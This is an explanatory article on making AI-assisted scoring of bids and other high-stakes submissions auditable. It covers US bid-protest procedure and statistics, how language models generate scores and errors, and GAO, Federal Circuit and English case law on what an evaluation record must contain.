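# Making AI-assisted scoring of bids and other high-stakes submissions auditable enough to survive a formal challenge

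## How scored competitions are run and challenged

In a scored competition, an organiser awards something scarce, such as a contract, a grant or a place on a course, by judging each written submission against criteria published beforehand. Governments do much of their buying this way. In a US federal purchase, the submission is called a proposal (or bid), and a losing company can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to how the agency ran the competition or made the award. An outside reviewer then checks whether the agency's file supports the result.

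Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are starting to be used in this work. According to *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026), a legal commentary for contractors in National Law Review, evaluators may be using them to summarise proposals, identify strengths and weaknesses and draft technical findings, often where the solicitation never mentioned AI. The company TRAX has already gone to court over alleged AI errors. An AI-assisted score is auditable if someone who took no part in producing it can check, from records the agency made at the time, what went into the model, what came out and what the human evaluators did with the output. The rules for that check are decades older than language models, and readers need to know the ordinary procedure to understand them.

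### From solicitation to award

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for federal purchasing, allows several ways of buying. Protests over scoring arise mostly in negotiated procurements, where the lowest price does not have to win and the agency may talk with bidders before choosing a winner.

The agency first issues a solicitation, usually a request for proposals. It describes what the agency wants to buy and lists the evaluation factors, often with subfactors, and their relative importance. An agency buying software support might state that technical approach counts for more than staffing, and that the two together count for significantly more than price. Companies design and price their proposals around these statements. They can also send the agency written questions before the deadline, and a one-word answer can settle what a requirement means.

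An evaluation panel, typically agency staff who know the subject, then reads the proposals. Members often work alone at first and write down findings, each a single judgment about a submission under a stated criterion. Under the FAR, a weakness is a flaw that increases the risk of unsuccessful performance. A deficiency is a material failure to meet a requirement, or a set of significant weaknesses that together make that risk unacceptable. Agencies usually define a strength as a feature that has merit, or exceeds a requirement, in a way that will benefit the government.

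The members then meet, argue and agree on a consensus report, in which they rate each factor. The rating is often an adjective such as "good" or "marginal", and sometimes a number or a colour. It only summarises the panel's findings. Two proposals can both earn a "good" for quite different reasons, so anyone choosing between them has to read the findings themselves. Price is analysed separately. If the agency wants to negotiate, it narrows the field to the most highly rated proposals, tells those bidders about their significant weaknesses and deficiencies, and invites revisions, which the panel then evaluates.

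One official, the source selection authority, makes the final choice. If the solicitation allows a tradeoff, this official decides whether a better proposal is worth its higher price. The official may use the panel's work or disagree with it, but must make an independent judgment and explain it in a written decision.

Losing bidders can then ask for a debriefing. The agency explains the significant weaknesses it found in the company's own proposal, gives the overall ratings of that company and the winner, and summarises why the winner won, but it does not go through the rival proposals point by point. National Law Review advises contractors to search debriefing material for possible traces of AI, such as near-identical phrases across findings or references to things the proposal never contained. The second sign is much better evidence, because a finding about absent content is an error whether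 a person or an AI produced it, while human panels were repeating phrases like "lacks sufficient detail" before AI tools existed.

### Who can protest, and where

Only an "interested party" may protest a federal procurement, meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest would be affected by the award or the failure to make one. A taxpayer does not qualify, and a company that ranked fifth usually does not either if it would have no chance of winning the contract even after a successful protest.

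Bidders can challenge a competition at different stages. In GAO's *Cinteot, Inc* (2026), a small business objected to the terms of a request for proposals. GAO's *The Ross Group Construction Corporation LLC* (2026) concerned a builder that an agency had excluded from a competition, and in GAO's *Fluor Federal Solutions, LLC* (2026), the protester challenged an award to another company. A complaint about the solicitation must normally arrive before proposals are due, so a bidder that objects to a use of AI announced in the solicitation normally cannot wait to see whether it wins before protesting.

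In these titles, GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress that decides most federal bid protests and issues recommendations. The other main forum is the US Court of Federal Claims, whose judges can issue binding orders, including injunctions that stop a contract. A company may also complain first to the agency running the competition, and may take a protest to the court after losing at GAO.

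Speed is a large part of GAO's appeal, since it must decide a protest within 100 days. GAO (2025) told Congress that it met this limit in every protest of fiscal 2025 (the US fiscal year ends on 30 September). It reported the same for fiscal 2026, although a government shutdown forced it to extend the deadlines of 249 pending cases by up to 43 days. A protester that files quickly enough, in many cases within five days of its debriefing, also triggers an automatic stay. The agency must then hold off performance of the contract until GAO decides, unless it formally finds that the work cannot wait. The court has no fixed deadline, and a company there must ask the judge to halt performance.

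GAO decides protests almost entirely on paper. The agency submits the relevant part of its file with a legal response, the protester comments, and a GAO attorney reviews the documents. In fiscal 2025, GAO held hearings in three cases, or 0.5 percent of the cases that the parties had fully developed. Evaluators therefore rarely explain themselves in person, and anything an agency wants a reviewer to know about its AI scorer has to be in the documents.

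When GAO sustains a protest, it most often recommends that the agency evaluate the proposals again, or correct the solicitation and let companies submit new proposals. It can also recommend that the agency pay the protester's costs of pursuing the protest and, if no better remedy is feasible, of preparing the proposal. In choosing a remedy, GAO considers factors such as how serious the error was, how much of the contract has been performed, and how urgent the purchase is. The court can order similar relief, but neither GAO nor the court can award lost profits.

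A dispute over military satellite terminals shows the limits of these remedies. According to GAO, the Air Force told bidders, in answer to a question, that terminals had to hold a particular certification when proposals were submitted. ATP Gov offered certified equipment for about $300 million. iGov Technologies won with an offer of about $180 million for a terminal that would need modification and then fresh certification. GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either redo the evaluation under the announced requirement or issue a new solicitation reflecting what it really needed. But ATP had missed the five-day window for obtaining a stay, so iGov had been performing the contract throughout. The Air Force agreed to pay ATP's protest costs but rejected GAO's other recommendations, citing delay, expense and national security. ATP could not go on to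 the Court of Federal Claims because the purchase was a delivery order under an existing contract, and a statute bars the court from hearing that kind of dispute. GAO then asked Congress to pass a private bill to repay ATP's proposal costs.

Such refusals are rare. The Air Force's was the only one GAO reported for fiscal 2025, and GAO reported none for fiscal 2026. In practice, an agency that loses at GAO should expect to redo the evaluation.

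State and local governments run their own protest systems. *GAO Reports Top Three Bid Protest Arguments of 2025*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, notes that many of them treat federal law as persuasive, so a scoring record built to federal standards has some value in state and local protests too.

### How often protests succeed

GAO publishes two measures of protesters' success, which differ widely. The sustain rate is the share of merits decisions that the protester won. The effectiveness rate is the share of all closed protests in which the protester got some form of relief, either because GAO sustained the protest or because the agency took corrective action before a decision.

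| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decisions on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

*Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025), by lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block, attributes the unusual jump in filings in 2023 to one large procurement that drew a great many protests. GAO also counts docket numbers rather than purchases. A second company also protested the award that Fluor challenged (GAO, *Reliance Test & Technology*, 2026). That protest has two more docket numbers, so this one contract accounts for at least three "cases".

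For an agency, the 52% matters more than the 14%. GAO closed 1,676 protests in fiscal 2025 (the rest of its caseload was cost claims and requests for reconsideration). Roughly 870 of those protests ended in some relief, but GAO sustained only 53. In nearly all the others, the agency took corrective action, which means it reviewed its own file after the protest came in and decided to fix something instead of defending it. A weak record tends to fail in the agency's own legal office, well before any ruling.

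GAO lists the most common grounds among the sustained protests as unreasonable technical evaluation, unreasonable cost or price evaluation, and unreasonable rejection of a proposal. The law firm Bradley notes in *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) that the last of these had never made the list before. GAO's example of the first is a case brought by the company emissary, in which the evaluators credited the winner with staff for the required 11 months when its proposal covered only 9. An AI scorer could easily make the same mistake, though GAO does not mention AI in this case. The ranking deserves some caution because it reflects only the few dozen protests that GAO sustained. It leaves out errors that agencies chose to correct rather than defend, and agencies do not have to say why they take corrective action.

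The recent fall in filings is also weak evidence that evaluations have improved. *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), from Covington, another law firm, attributes the 2025 decline mainly to an overhaul of federal purchasing that cut the number of awards. Some disputes may also have moved to the Court of Federal Claims, where protest filings rose from 123 in fiscal 2022 to 266 in fiscal 2024, according to *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*, a post on the contracting-law blog SmallGovCon. The post gives this rise as part of the reason for GAO's lower numbers. The court publishes no sustain rate, so official figures don't show whether protesters do better there.

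### How a language model scores a proposal

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers set the function's billions of internal numbers by training it to predict the next token in a large collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To produce an answer, the software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

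Such a model needs no special machinery to score proposals. The operator writes a prompt containing the rubric (the criterion and a description of what each score level means), the proposal or the relevant part of it, and the format for the answer. The model then generates a finding and a number. In many set-ups it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. It generates the score the same way it generates the rest of its answer, by picking a token such as "7".

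That is one reason why a second run can give a different score. Suppose that, at the point where the number is due, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "7", 0.25 to "6" and 0.15 to "8". If the software draws at random from these probabilities, two runs will agree only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. A setting called temperature controls the spread. The model produces a raw value z for each token, and the software converts these values into probabilities with the formula

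p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Halving T from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The "7" in the example rises to about 81%, and two runs now agree about 68% of the time. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token.

Even then the output can change. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the numbers, and on a busy server that order can depend on what other requests it is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. If that happens early in the chain of thought, everything after it may differ, including the score. Some providers do not let users set the temperature, and a provider may replace a model without changing its name. Small changes to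 the prompt, such as a reworded instruction, can also change a score. Identical output every time makes a score repeatable, but the score can still be wrong.

Invented facts, called hallucinations, come from the same source. Training makes accurate statements more likely, but the model does not separately check each sentence against the proposal as it writes. If companies of a certain kind usually hold a certain certificate, "the offeror's certified staff" is a likely phrase, and it may appear in a finding about a company that never claimed to hold one. The risk grows when the software gives the model only excerpts of a long proposal, because the model may invent plausible content for the pages it didn't receive or report that something on those pages is missing from the proposal. Newer models make these mistakes less often, but they still make them, and the mistakes read as fluently as the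 correct findings.

### Grants, examinations and a running example

Research funders and examination boards work in much the same way. A grant panel scores applications against criteria in the funding call, and an official or council decides whom to fund. Examiners mark scripts against a marking scheme, and the board turns marks into grades. Applicants and candidates can often ask for a review, but usually on narrower grounds than a bidder and with less access to the file.

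The example used throughout is an invented procurement in which an agency wants a company to run its help desk and maintain its case-management software. Five companies, A to E, submit proposals, and the solicitation lists 24 criteria apart from price. Each proposal needs a finding under each criterion, which makes 120 findings. The AI scorer, meaning the language model with its prompt and settings, assesses one proposal against one criterion at a time. It proposes a finding, cites the passage the finding is based on, and suggests a score from 1 to 10. A panel of three people reviews the proposed findings and prepares the ratings. The source selection authority then picks Company B over the cheaper Company D, which files a protest after its debriefing.

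D's lawyers can now compare each of D's 24 findings with the matching one for B, and check all 48 against the proposals. If each of the 120 findings the AI scorer proposed had an independent 2% chance of containing an invented fact, the chance that none did would be 0.98 to the power of 120, or about 9%. Unless the panel caught the errors, the agency would probably be defending a file with two or three false statements, and D would need only one that could have changed the outcome.

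## What review bodies have required of a scoring record

GAO does not rescore proposals, so Company D could not win its protest by persuading GAO that its proposal deserved an 8 instead of the panel's 6. In *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), where two companies challenged an intelligence-analysis order worth about $815 million, GAO described its job as examining the record to see whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the solicitation and procurement law. GAO will sustain a protest if the agency's conclusions depart from the stated criteria, lack a reasonable basis or are undocumented, but not if the protester merely disagrees with the evaluators.

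An agency can therefore win with a score that GAO's attorneys would never have given, and it can lose if they cannot tell from the file how the evaluators reached a score, even one they might have thought fair. The protester must also show that the error affected its chances of winning the contract.

### Conclusions the proposal supports

In awarding a maintenance contract for 18 Army Reserve sites, the Army Corps of Engineers first failed the reasonableness test and later passed it. BryMak & Associates won the contract, and the incumbent, Enviremedial Services, protested. GAO's *Enviremedial Services, Inc* (2025) explains that a past contract counted as relevant only if the bidder or a member of its team had held it as prime contractor. BryMak listed a contract held by another company, BryMak Eagle Pro LLC. The evaluators credited the work to BryMak, although its proposal neither named Eagle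 Pro as a team member nor explained the connection. During the protest, the Corps said that Eagle Pro was a joint venture that included BryMak. GAO found no support for this in the proposal or the government's contractor register, and ruled that crediting BryMak with the work was unreasonable.

An AI scorer could easily make this mistake. The two company names are nearly identical, and a finding that cited the right page of the proposal would look well supported.

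The Corps then evaluated the proposals again. By the time of GAO's decision in *Enviremedial Services, Inc* (2026), it had company records and emails supporting its account of the joint venture. Enviremedial did not pursue that point and argued instead that BryMak's record, in which most ratings were only "satisfactory", could not earn the top confidence rating. GAO disagreed. Under the solicitation, the evaluators had to judge whether a bidder had an overall satisfactory record on relevant work, so they could reasonably draw a generous conclusion from BryMak's. Enviremedial's stricter reading might have been reasonable too, but GAO had no reason to choose between them.

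### The announced criteria

Federal statutes require agencies to evaluate proposals solely on the factors in the solicitation. But a solicitation can't list every detail evaluators might care about, so GAO allows them to consider matters "logically encompassed" by the stated criteria, as long as those matters are clearly connected to the criteria.

In the Amentum case, the Defense Intelligence Agency asked bidders about staff skills, training and the handover from the existing contractor. Its evaluators credited the winner, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), for plans to improve the skills of the current workforce, which they called "upskilling". They marked Amentum down for not mentioning it. Amentum objected that this was an unstated criterion. GAO rejected the objection because the solicitation plainly covered training, recruitment and transition, and upskilling belonged under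 all of them. (Amentum won on a different ground, unequal treatment, because it had in fact talked about upskilling.)

In a State Department purchase of IT services, the solicitation let evaluators award strengths for innovation but did not provide for weaknesses where innovation was missing. According to the legal news service PubKGroup, the agency gave Business Integra a weakness because it thought the company had claimed an innovation it did not have, conduct the agency called "perfidious". GAO held that even a false claim of innovation would not justify a weakness. An operator who prompts an AI scorer to list strengths and weaknesses under every criterion may be asking for findings that the solicitation does not allow.

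Evaluators can also invent a requirement without noticing. In *N&S Property Services, LLC* (2026), GAO sustained a protest against the Department of Homeland Security because neither the criteria nor the proposal supported the agency's negative findings. Bradley (2026), whose lawyers represented N&S, concludes that agencies may not penalise a bidder for leaving out documents the solicitation did not ask for. An AI scorer might break this rule by marking down a help-desk proposal for lacking a risk register, just because such proposals usually contain one.

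An agency can also make the opposite mistake and skip something it did announce. In a June 2026 decision about a Department of Veterans Affairs purchase, GAO sustained part of a protest over the solicitation's terms for judging past performance. Centre Law Group concludes in *GAO Reminds Agencies that "Less Favorable" Doesn't Mean "Ignored"* that evaluators who have promised to view some experience less favourably must still consider it.

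Where a solicitation weights factors separately, an agency also may not exaggerate one factor by repeatedly rewarding or penalising a single benefit or drawback. It may count the same feature under several criteria if the feature is relevant to each. Amentum complained that the evaluators had counted upskilling three times in GDIT's favour and twice against Amentum. GAO found no violation because each finding concerned a different part of the work, such as training, pre-employment screening, or transition.

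The set-up in the running example makes this rule easy to break. The AI scorer assesses one criterion at a time, so when it credits Company B's overnight staffing under "availability", it has no record of having credited the same staffing under "technical approach". Both credits may be legitimate, but someone has to compare the 24 findings and either record why both should stand or remove one.

### Reasons specific enough to check

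The clearest recent ruling on documentation is GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025), which concerned a contract for accounting support at the Federal Election Commission. Castro bid $1,793,354, the lowest of seven prices, and was rated "marginal" technically. The winner, Contracts Management Enterprises, was rated "outstanding" and bid about 2% more.

The evaluators recorded one weakness against Castro. In a single sentence, they faulted the company for lacking "the specific details and timeline details" that they said the statement of work required. The statement of work did not ask for timelines. When Castro pointed this out, the FEC accused it of cherry-picking a phrase and said the problem was a general lack of detail. The FEC noted that the relevant section contained at least 40 requirements, but didn't name one that Castro had failed to address.

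The evaluators had also recorded a deficiency because Castro's offer lacked a "structured response" matching the listed tasks. Castro protested that its offer followed the tasks in order. The FEC replied that the finding did not concern how the offer was organised, though its evaluators had used the same words twice. GAO compared the documents, found that Castro's subheadings matched the tasks, and concluded that it had no basis for finding the evaluation reasonable.

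Making these findings longer would not have made them adequate. An AI scorer can write three fluent paragraphs about insufficient detail and still give a reviewer no more to check than the FEC's sentence gave GAO. A usable finding names the requirement, identifies what the proposal offers in response, and explains the gap. Evaluators have to make clear what is missing, but they don't have to describe every page they searched to prove it isn't there.

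An agency also does not have to keep every document it produces during an evaluation. According to GAO, an agency that discards material or never creates it risks being left with a record that cannot support its decision. GAO was satisfied, for instance, with some parts of the Corps's first evaluation of BryMak even though it called them "somewhat sparse". An agency using an AI scorer can apply the same reasoning to logs and drafts. It may lose a protest if it has not kept the only text that explains a low rating, but a missing draft that nobody relied on may do no harm.

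Law360's *The 5 Most Important Bid Protest Decisions of 2025* (2026), written by Bradley lawyers, includes Castro mainly because of a separate conflict-of-interest ruling. On documentation, GAO applied settled law, citing precedents that go back more than a decade.

### Reasons for choosing the winner

Even when the evaluation findings are good, the source selection authority's written decision must also withstand review. The FEC's tradeoff covered only the three highest-rated offers and left out the four rated "marginal", including Castro's, although the solicitation did not make that rating disqualifying. GAO held that an agency cannot drop an acceptable, cheaper offer without considering its price, or limit the comparison to the top-rated group without assessing how the others differ. An agency that let an AI scorer's ranking decide which acceptable proposals reached the tradeoff would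 risk the same ruling.

In the first Enviremedial decision, the official compared the two bidders on little more than their ratings. Enviremedial was rated "outstanding" on understanding the work and BryMak "good". Both had the top past-performance ratings, and BryMak's price was 2.1% lower. The official treated past performance as equal and chose BryMak. Under the solicitation, however, bidders would get more consideration for certain kinds of experience, such as work across many dispersed sites, and the evaluators had found all five of Enviremedial's contracts "very relevant", compared with three of BryMak's. GAO sustained the protest because ratings are only a guide, and the official also had to give reasons for the decision itself.

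On the second attempt, the ratings, prices and winner stayed the same, but the explanation changed. The official acknowledged that Enviremedial had more experience, then pointed to three "marginal" ratings in an interim report on one of its very relevant contracts. The official judged that the risk they indicated outweighed the extra experience, and that Enviremedial's small technical advantage did not justify its higher price. Enviremedial called the three ratings a "mere blip" in an excellent record, and a different official might have agreed. GAO denied the protest because it could follow the comparison and see that the official knew about the evidence on both sides.

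### The FAR before and after the overhaul

For negotiated procurements, the codified FAR sets out documentation duties in *Subpart 15.3*, on source selection. Section 15.305 requires an agency to evaluate proposals solely on the stated factors and to document the relative strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support the evaluation. It permits any rating method, including numbers, so an AI scorer's 1-to-10 scale is not a problem in itself. Section 15.308 requires a comparative assessment against all the criteria, independent judgment and a documented decision. The document must explain the rationale for business judgments and tradeoffs, including the benefits associated with extra cost, but it need not quantify those tradeoffs.

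An executive order of April 2025 began a rewrite of the whole FAR. Until the formal rules are finished, agencies are adopting the new text through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified version. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) requires defence contracting officers to use the revised Part 15 from 16 March 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), a major civilian buying agency, has also issued a deviation.

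Formal rulemaking has started more slowly. The White House budget office announced the first of three releases of proposed rules in June (OMB, 2026). The council responsible for the FAR plans 12 rules in all, and the first four cover 20 parts of the regulation, according to Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

The section numbers have changed, and *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (Edwards, 2025) lists the old and new ones side by side. Proposal evaluation has moved from 15.305 to 15.202, and the source selection decision from 15.308 to 15.205. In the new text, 15.305 deals with contractors' estimating systems, and 15.308 no longer exists. A language model trained on decades of older decisions is likely to cite the old numbers, so someone should check any citation it drafts against the version of the FAR that governs the solicitation.

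A comparison of the two texts by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the tradeoff section no longer contains its own instruction to document the rationale. The section still says that the anticipated benefits of a more expensive proposal must merit the additional cost, but agencies now have to look to 15.205 for a duty to record the reasons.

The new definition of a deficiency is also narrower. It no longer includes a combination of significant weaknesses, only a failure to meet a material requirement, meaning one that affects price, quantity, quality or delivery, or that bidders must meet when they submit. An AI scorer prompted with the old definition could label several weaknesses together as a deficiency when the applicable rule no longer does. The definition of a weakness still relies on the word "flaw", which Edwards calls "ridiculous" for its vagueness, so a rubric needs examples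 of flaws.

These changes do not let agencies keep a less detailed record. The duty to use only the announced factors comes from statute, and GSA lists the relevant statutes among those the new Part 15 retains. GAO's documentation requirement does not depend on Part 15 either, because GAO needs enough in the file to review the decision. The Amentum competition ran under FAR subpart 16.5, and GAO still sustained both protests because the evaluation was unsupported and inadequately documented.

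### Explanations that arrive after the protest

When an agency explains a thin record after someone challenges it, GAO generally considers the explanation if it fills in details behind a conclusion already in the record and is credible and consistent with that record. GAO gives little weight to explanations that the original record contradicts or does not support.

In the first Enviremedial case, the Corps' evaluators had written that two contracts performed by BryMak's teammate, CB Facilities Solutions (CBFS), "included work by BryMak". During the protest, the Corps conceded that BryMak had done no work on them and said the phrase was a typographical error for "included work by CBFS". GAO did not believe this explanation, because the preceding sentence already attributed the contracts to CBFS, which would have made the corrected sentence redundant, and a chart elsewhere in the report also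 listed both companies as performing the work.

GAO usually cites its 1997 decision in Boeing Sikorsky Aircraft Support on this subject. In that case, it gave greater weight to the evaluation documents than to new judgments the agency had prepared during the protest, because an agency defending itself in an adversarial process may no longer be giving its fair and considered view. For the same reason, GAO gave little weight to the Corps's argument that BryMak would have received the top rating and the contract even without the disputed references.

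Business Integra's case involved a failure of version control. The agency had removed a weakness after an earlier protest, but it reappeared in the new selection decision. The agency called it a "legacy comment" that had not affected the award. According to PubKGroup, GAO noted that the agency had cited the weakness in that decision as a difference between the bidders. Software that reuses earlier text could repeat this mistake in many evaluations.

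An agency may reach a different result when it re-evaluates a proposal, but it needs to explain a large change. In the second Enviremedial protest, the company relied on eAlliant, a 2015 decision in which an agency had removed six strengths from an essentially unchanged proposal without saying why. GAO distinguished that case because the Corps's evaluators had recorded the three "marginal" ratings both times, and the official was now making a comparison that should have been made at the start. If an agency reruns an AI scorer on a newer model and six strengths disappear, the case will look much more like eAlliant than Enviremedial.

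The Court of Federal Claims applies a related but stricter principle, named after SEC v. Chenery Corp. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles from earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on other grounds offered later. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and won in 1947. The Corps's two decisions followed much the same course.

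Under Chenery, a court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. If the court sends the matter back, the agency can explain those grounds more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it cannot use new reasons to defend the old decision. Courts will still uphold an imperfectly written explanation if they can reasonably discern how the agency reached its decision. GAO weighs a late explanation, whereas a court first asks whether it may consider one at all. Since a disappointed bidder can often go from GAO to the court, the record should be good enough for both.

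Suppose the panel recorded that Company D named nobody to manage the handover from the current contractor. After the protest, a panel member could point to the staffing table the panel had checked at the time. Suppose the agency instead used the AI scorer to generate an explanation for D's low score after the protest, and the explanation was that the handover schedule was too short. That would be a new reason, and the agency could not safely present it as the panel's own.

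### Errors that could have changed the result

GAO sustains a protest only if the protester shows competitive prejudice, meaning a reasonable possibility that it would have had a substantial chance of receiving the award without the agency's error. The protester need not prove that it would have won, and GAO resolves doubts in the protester's favour.

This bar is low in a close competition. SOS International, which also protested, had the same "high confidence" rating as the winner and only one negative finding. GAO could find no support for that finding in the recording of the company's presentation. Without it, neither SOS International nor the winner would have had any negative findings. GAO could not say which would then have ranked first, and that uncertainty was enough to meet the bar.

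An agency can lose a protest even when some of its criticisms of the protester's bid are valid. GDIT argued that Amentum could not show prejudice if even one of the negative findings against it was valid. GAO rejected the argument because the agency had ranked the companies on the basis of the disputed findings. Castro had stopped contesting one of its two deficiencies, but GAO still gave it the benefit of the doubt about what a proper evaluation would have found. Castro's case for prejudice was unusually strong, however, because the winner also supplied staff to the office running the purchase, and GAO presumes prejudice from an actual or potential conflict of interest of that kind.

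An agency can answer a challenge better when its file shows how each finding affected the ratings and the final decision. If the AI scorer invented a fact about D but the panel removed it before agreeing a rating, the error probably harmed nobody. But if the panel accepted the finding and the source selection authority mentioned it when choosing B, recalculating the average will not resolve the problem.

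### How English courts have treated evaluators' notes

English judges have examined scores more closely. In Energysolutions v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2016), a consortium that had lost by just over one percentage point challenged the award of a contract to decommission 12 nuclear sites. English courts give evaluators latitude and intervene for "manifest error", meaning a clear mistake rather than a debatable judgment. The High Court found many such errors, worked out what the affected scores should have been, and concluded that the consortium would have won. It also criticised the authority for discouraging evaluators from making and keeping notes. The authority later settled for nearly £100 million.

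Lancashire Care v Lancashire County Council (2018) dealt more directly with the record. Two National Health Service trusts had lost a contract for children's public health services to Virgin Care. The council's evaluators scored the bids separately, then met to agree final scores. To explain those scores, the council relied on notes typed at the meeting. The High Court found that the notes did not adequately explain why the panel had given the scores it did, and that the evaluators' evidence at trial could not make up for this. It set the award decision aside.

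The Lancashire ruling is relevant to any panel that edits AI output. A file might contain the AI scorer's proposed 7, three evaluators' private scores of 5, 6 and 8, comments supporting both higher and lower scores, and an agreed 6. A court could see every input and still not know why the panel chose 6. Both cases predate the Procurement Act 2023, which has governed new English procurements since February 2025. The Act requires buyers to send bidders summaries of how they assessed the bids, so bidders may now discover weak reasons earlier.

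### What the tests require of an AI scorer's record

Here the record includes the AI scorer's prompt and output, the panel's changes, and the final decision.

| Test | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| The submission supports the conclusion | A citation from each finding to the passage it relies on, and the name of the evaluator who confirmed that the passage supports it |
| The evaluation follows the stated criteria | The exact criterion beside each finding, a prompt that adds no requirements, and a short explanation wherever a finding relies on something the criterion does not name |
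| One feature does not count repeatedly without reason | A check across criteria for repeated features, with the reason each separate credit or penalty is relevant |
| The reasons are specific | For each weakness or deficiency, the requirement concerned, what the submission offers, and what is missing or risky |
| The award rests on a comparison | A written comparison of the important differences between submissions, including cheaper acceptable ones, and the reason for paying any extra cost |
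| The reasons date from the evaluation | Dated versions of the AI output, the panel's edits and the agreed reasons, with any later explanation marked as later |
| A new evaluation accounts for changes | A list of findings added, removed or materially changed, with reasons, including any change of model or prompt |
| The effect of an error is traceable | A link from each finding to the rating it influenced and to any use of it in the award decision |

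## Whether the law asks for a justification or for the cause of a score

An agency could keep every document in the table above and still not know why its AI scorer proposed a 6 for Company D. Suppose the recorded reason is that D's proposal doesn't name a handover manager, as the solicitation requires, and the panel confirms the omission. An engineer then replaces D's name with B's throughout the proposal, changes nothing else, and runs the AI scorer 50 times on each version, and the average score rises from 6.1 to 7.8.

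The missing manager is a justification for the 6 because it supports the score, whoever or whatever came up with it. A causal explanation identifies what produced the score, which here includes the company's name. The missing manager may also be a cause, which the engineer could test by adding a manager to the proposal and running it again. If the average stayed at 6.1, the recorded reason would be true and would support the score, but it would not have affected how the model produced that score.

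If bid-protest law requires only a justification for a score, the agency may not need to know what caused the score. It could then do without interpretability methods, which explain a model's output from its inputs or internal computation.

### The argument that a good justification is enough

The argument runs as follows:

1. Reviewers decide a protest by reading the record and judging whether the stated reasons are reasonable and fit the solicitation.
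2. They rarely question officials about how they arrived at those reasons.
3. Human evaluators can't fully explain what led them to a 6 instead of a 7 either, and reviewers do not overturn awards for that.
4. An AI scorer should get the same treatment, so an agency with sound recorded reasons need not know what produced the score.

The usual authority for not questioning officials about their decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for firms that handled livestock sales at the Kansas City stockyards, and the firms fought the order for years. At trial, their lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the enormous record and what he had discussed with subordinates. They emphasized a memorandum from one of his officials that he had disregarded. The Supreme Court held that he should never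 have had to answer. Judges do not face such questions about their rulings, and the Court thought the administrative process deserved equal respect. In rejecting a claim that the Secretary was biased, it also assumed that officials like him were "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

None of this gives a reviewer much reason to shield a language model. A model has no judicial independence to protect, and the engineer who ran the AI scorer 100 times did not have to put an official on the witness stand. The agency has a better argument if it compares the scorer's output to the subordinate's memorandum, which the Secretary was free to follow or ignore. If a panel treats a proposed finding as advice, checks it and makes its own decision, a reviewer can judge the panel's reasons without asking where the advice came from. The comparison fails if the panel just copies the finding.

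Reading the record is also not enough when it contains no reasons. In *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, considered a US Navy contract for maintenance and cleaning at an air station in Sigonella, Italy. The winner was a joint venture of three companies. An Italian court had placed all three in receivership and had found that a man who had controlled two of them was involved in a Mafia organisation and had rigged bids for earlier contracts at the base.

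Before making the award, the Navy's contracting officer had to determine that the joint venture had a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. The officer signed a statement to that effect and gave no reasons, although company papers available at the time still listed the man as a technical manager and signatory of one of the three companies.

The regulations did not require reasons for a favourable determination, and courts presume that officials act properly. A challenger bears a heavy burden in overcoming that presumption. In this case, the court found that the evidence in front of the officer raised doubts serious enough to order a limited deposition, meaning questioning under oath outside the courtroom. The losing bidder could ask what information the officer had and what the officer's conclusion was based on. Citing Morgan, the court ruled out questions about the officer's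 thought process. The bidder had also challenged its own exclusion from the competition. The officer had recorded explicit reasons for the exclusion, including that the technical proposal needed a complete rewrite, and the court upheld it without any testimony.

The distinction between basis and thought process helps the agency only up to a point. The deposition was meant to recover the grounds this particular officer had relied on, so a post hoc rationale from a government lawyer would not have sufficed. Bid-protest law therefore requires slightly more than a justification that supports the decision. The decision-maker must also have adopted that justification at the time.

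Suppose D's lawyers were allowed to ask a panel member on what basis the panel gave D a 6. "We looked for a handover manager and found none" would be a complete answer. A panel member who said "The AI scorer proposed a 6 and it seemed about right" would be citing a conclusion without knowing the grounds for it. Asking the model would not recover those grounds, because it has no memory of the earlier run.

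D might want to use the engineer's experiment to overcome the presumption that the officials acted properly. In Impresa, the contracting officer already had the damaging evidence, and the Federal Circuit expressly left open whether evidence from outside the record could have the same effect. D's position would be stronger if the agency had run the experiment itself during the evaluation and filed the result.

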